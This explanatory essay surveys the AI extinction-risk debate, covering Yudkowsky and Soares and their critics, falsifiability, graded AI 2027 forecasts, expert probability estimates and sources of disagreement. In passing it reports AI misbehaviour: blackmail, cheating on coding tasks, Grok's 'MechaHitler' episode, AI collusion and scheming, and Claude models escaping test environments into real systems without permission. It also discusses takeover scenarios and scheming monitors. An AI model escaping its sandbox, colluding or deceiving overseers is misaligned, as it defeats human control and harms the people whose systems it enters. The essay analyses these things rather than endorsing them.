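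Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, that other AIs would collude with one another instead of protecting people, and that humanity responds badly to shocks. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that is clever enough to help with alignment research and still safe to use. Companies could also have cheap models check a stronger system's memory and messages for signs of scheming. Much of the Sable story depends on carelessness, since Galvanic does no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. These points make 99.8% very hard to defend for any of the links, but they don't make the risk small, and Kraus doesn't say they do.

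### Whether anything could prove the argument wrong

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more basic complaint about the same book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer, since they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and wrote partly because critics had told them the company would destroy the world. They think a theory of how training shapes AI should predict something about today's systems, and that a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence is unfalsifiable in practice. They don't ask for a murderous superintelligence as evidence.

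They argue that its most natural prediction would be that people catch AIs plotting, which rarely or never happens in millions of daily conversations. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly motives, since companies trained the AI to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, they say, but nobody should take it seriously without a specific reason. Khlaaf makes the same complaint in the CNN story that Scripps News carried, saying that science requires falsifiability "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments".

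A defender who signs as S.K. replied to the Mechanize essay almost paragraph by paragraph. S.K. points out that no existing model could keep running without people or take over, so one with hostile aims would gain nothing by attacking now. What people observe fits that explanation, but it also fits an AI with no hostile aims, so the reply answers an objection to the theory without giving evidence for it. It does expose a weakness in the cookie comparison. People trust a colleague partly because they have known many colleagues, including some who could have got away with murder, but nobody has experience with AIs that could.

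The two sides also interpret the same incidents in opposite ways. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour as signs of alien drives, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, and the time xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all recognisably human, even the last, since Hitler was human. S.K. cites GPT-4o, which developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. adds that human drives would not be very reassuring, because preventing an AI from going wrong might then be as hard as preventing Germans from embracing Nazism. The spiral persona is better evidence of alien drives than the other incidents, which do little to distinguish the theories because either could explain them afterwards.

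Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. Nobody can test this yet, but it may still be true. Building one and surviving would refute the claim, but they wrote their book to stop people from trying.

More of the dispute over gradual improvement can be tested. Barnett and colleagues write that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them. They expect this to keep working through a long middle period, when AIs would be like Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which can't conquer the world. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that testing an AI safely differs from dealing with one that could kill people, much as testing a spacecraft on a stand differs from flying it near Mars. Kraus objects that they never make clear why the change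 from one situation to the other would be so abrupt. If it were gradual, companies would get warnings, but these would help only if the companies stopped, and in *AI 2027* OpenBrain votes to continue after getting one.

### What 2026 did to a sceptic's checklist

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compared Good's chain of reasoning with what happened from 2023 to 2025. As of the end of November 2025, he found no sustained self-improvement, no strategic awareness in AI systems and no lethal misalignment that resisted correction. Gains in self-improvement experiments had been modest and had levelled off after a cycle or two. People had made every major advance in how models were built. Spending on research had grown about fivefold since 2020, while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI, had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6.

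Some of this was weak even then. MMLU scores can't go above 100, and the best models were already near 90, so the gains had to shrink. El Louadi also presented a smooth curve of falling loss as proof that nothing had suddenly sped up. But he took the curve from a standard formula for how loss falls as computing power grows, not from measured losses, so it would have been smooth whatever the AI was doing.

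OpenAI's measured loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before, and the company credits AI with some of the design work on its latest models. El Louadi's case is therefore completely out of date on measured losses and partly out of date on AI's role in designing models.

His table of risks lists "None observed" beside superintelligence misalignment. That remains true because nobody has observed a superintelligence, but weaker systems have since done harm he might not have expected. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from outside companies' test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Anthropic said it had deliberately run the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards and that mistakes in setting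 up the environments had contributed. The models' actions were misaligned, though very far from lethal.

El Louadi's main point still holds if "sustained" and "autonomous" are read strictly. METR thinks AI caused most of the recent speedup at Anthropic, but people there still choose the goals, and nobody has yet seen AI repeatedly improve itself without them. El Louadi also argues that talk of extinction distracts the public from surveillance and from the handful of companies that control most computing power. He could be right about whom the talk benefits, but that doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

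### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The charge of unfalsifiability applies much less to *AI 2027*, because it made dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compares the first year of its scenario with what happened.

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 74.5%, up from 72% |
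| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A valuation of $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached it in October |
| A lead of 3 to 9 months over other companies | 0 to 2 months |

The group judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Of the measures in the table, the coding test fell furthest short, with scores rising 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. A simple average of the fifteen individual predictions would have given 75%, but the group didn't want the seven about computing power to dominate. Most of the predictions without numbers were on pace, though AI Futures Project admits that some described things already true at publication.

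The *AI 2027 tracker*, an outside scorecard from about April 2026, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and four as behind. It rated the other 22 as still emerging or too early to test.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would have lasted from late 2027 to mid-2029, or somewhat later after adjusting for slower growth in chips and staff. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. METR then published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if METR was right, AI was already speeding up AI research by an amount reached five months later in *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given this less than a 4% chance.

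All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean that a company would rather rely on the AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median date for this had been about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

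The February and November results are compatible because one covers many measures for 2025 and the other covers a single quantity at one company a year later. But a forecast that moves by three years after one report was never very firm. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline, and notes that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot.

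Nearly all the predictions that anyone has been able to grade are about AI companies and their products. If a forecaster was right about OpenAI's revenue, that is some reason to trust their predictions about next year's models, but very little reason to trust their predictions about what Consensus-1 would do to the prairies.

### What people mean by 10 per cent

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the best-known estimate of 2026 when he backed Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that the figure is Hubinger's own, not Anthropic's. MyJoyOnline reports that he also called the risk from existing models "low".

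Other statements from around the same time sound similar but differ in outcome and date. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger and Coxon. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected a fairly gradual and safe transition, gave his warning as he joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

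| Who | Outcome | By when | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | "within the next decade" | ">10%" |
| Coxon | AI kills "us all" | "by the end of the decade" | "could" |
| Soares, in the CNN story that Scripps News carried | Literally everyone dies | No date | "the most likely outcome" |
| Christiano | Irreversible loss of control, in which "most people could die" | "the very near term" | "meaningful risk" |

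Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, and Coxon's ends around 2030. Christiano's warning is about "most people" dying, which could leave up to four billion alive, so it isn't a forecast of extinction. Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who complains that some people use "losing control" to mean that everyone dies, while others use it to mean a gradual loss of influence. Many of these distinctions are lost when people repeat the numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher" for AI catastrophe, a word that could cover every row of the table.

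Greenblatt's estimate gives a rough check on Hubinger's. Greenblatt thinks an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. At that rate, a 10% chance of extinction would require a 40% chance of takeover, and a higher one if extinction had to happen by 2036. So Hubinger either thinks takeover is very likely or expects it to be deadlier than Greenblatt does.

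Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to such numbers altogether. Most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. This is a fair reason for caution about relying on the figure. Hubinger's expertise is also more relevant to whether an AI would have bad goals than to whether it could reach every survivor, which RAND's researchers thought would be very hard. Still, giving a number helps readers understand what he means, since "could kill all humans" might otherwise mean one chance in two or one in a million.

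Larger groups give lower figures. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Others were asked about the same outcomes caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower possibility can't be more likely than the broader one, so this seems to be the same mistake the forecasters made about Poland, and the change of wording doubled the median. The survey also predates nearly all the evidence about AI speeding up AI research.

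In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%, against 3% among specialists. The same forecasters gave AI only about a 2% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July of that year. They underestimated how fast AI would improve, but they may still have been right that killing everyone is difficult.

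None of these estimates covers the chance that other life would die along with people. Multiplying Hubinger's 10% by a guess for the rest of the biosphere wouldn't work, because his estimate covers only ten years and heat from a scorched surface would take tens of thousands of years to reach the deepest microbes. The rest of the biosphere could also die while people survive, as in Greenblatt's case of people kept alive in shelters.

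### Where the two sides part

In *Why They Disagree*, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong studied why people reach such different answers. They used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises. They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises where the arguments in each pair first diverged. About 40% of these disagreements concerned what causes what, 26% forecasts, 19% present-day facts and only 11% values.

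The disagreement between Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they differ over whether safety measures can keep pace and whether anyone could recover from a failure. LeCun expects progress to be gradual, with good AIs defending people against bad ones much as a spam filter does. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to run without bugs for a century or more.

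Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and few of them may share Faggella's hope that machines will succeed us, so the study probably understates how much values matter. The language models also did most of the sorting, although two people checked the arguments the models had extracted for thirty speakers. But a separate project, in which opposing experts argued for months and hardly changed their views, also traced their disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes.

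The optimists' most common argument in *Why They Disagree* was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Faster progress in AI research has made that much harder to defend in 2026. The optimists also argued that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people, because people design it and it didn't evolve. The pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Faster progress does little to settle these last two arguments, because it is evidence about how soon a superintelligence might arrive and says very little about what goals it would have.
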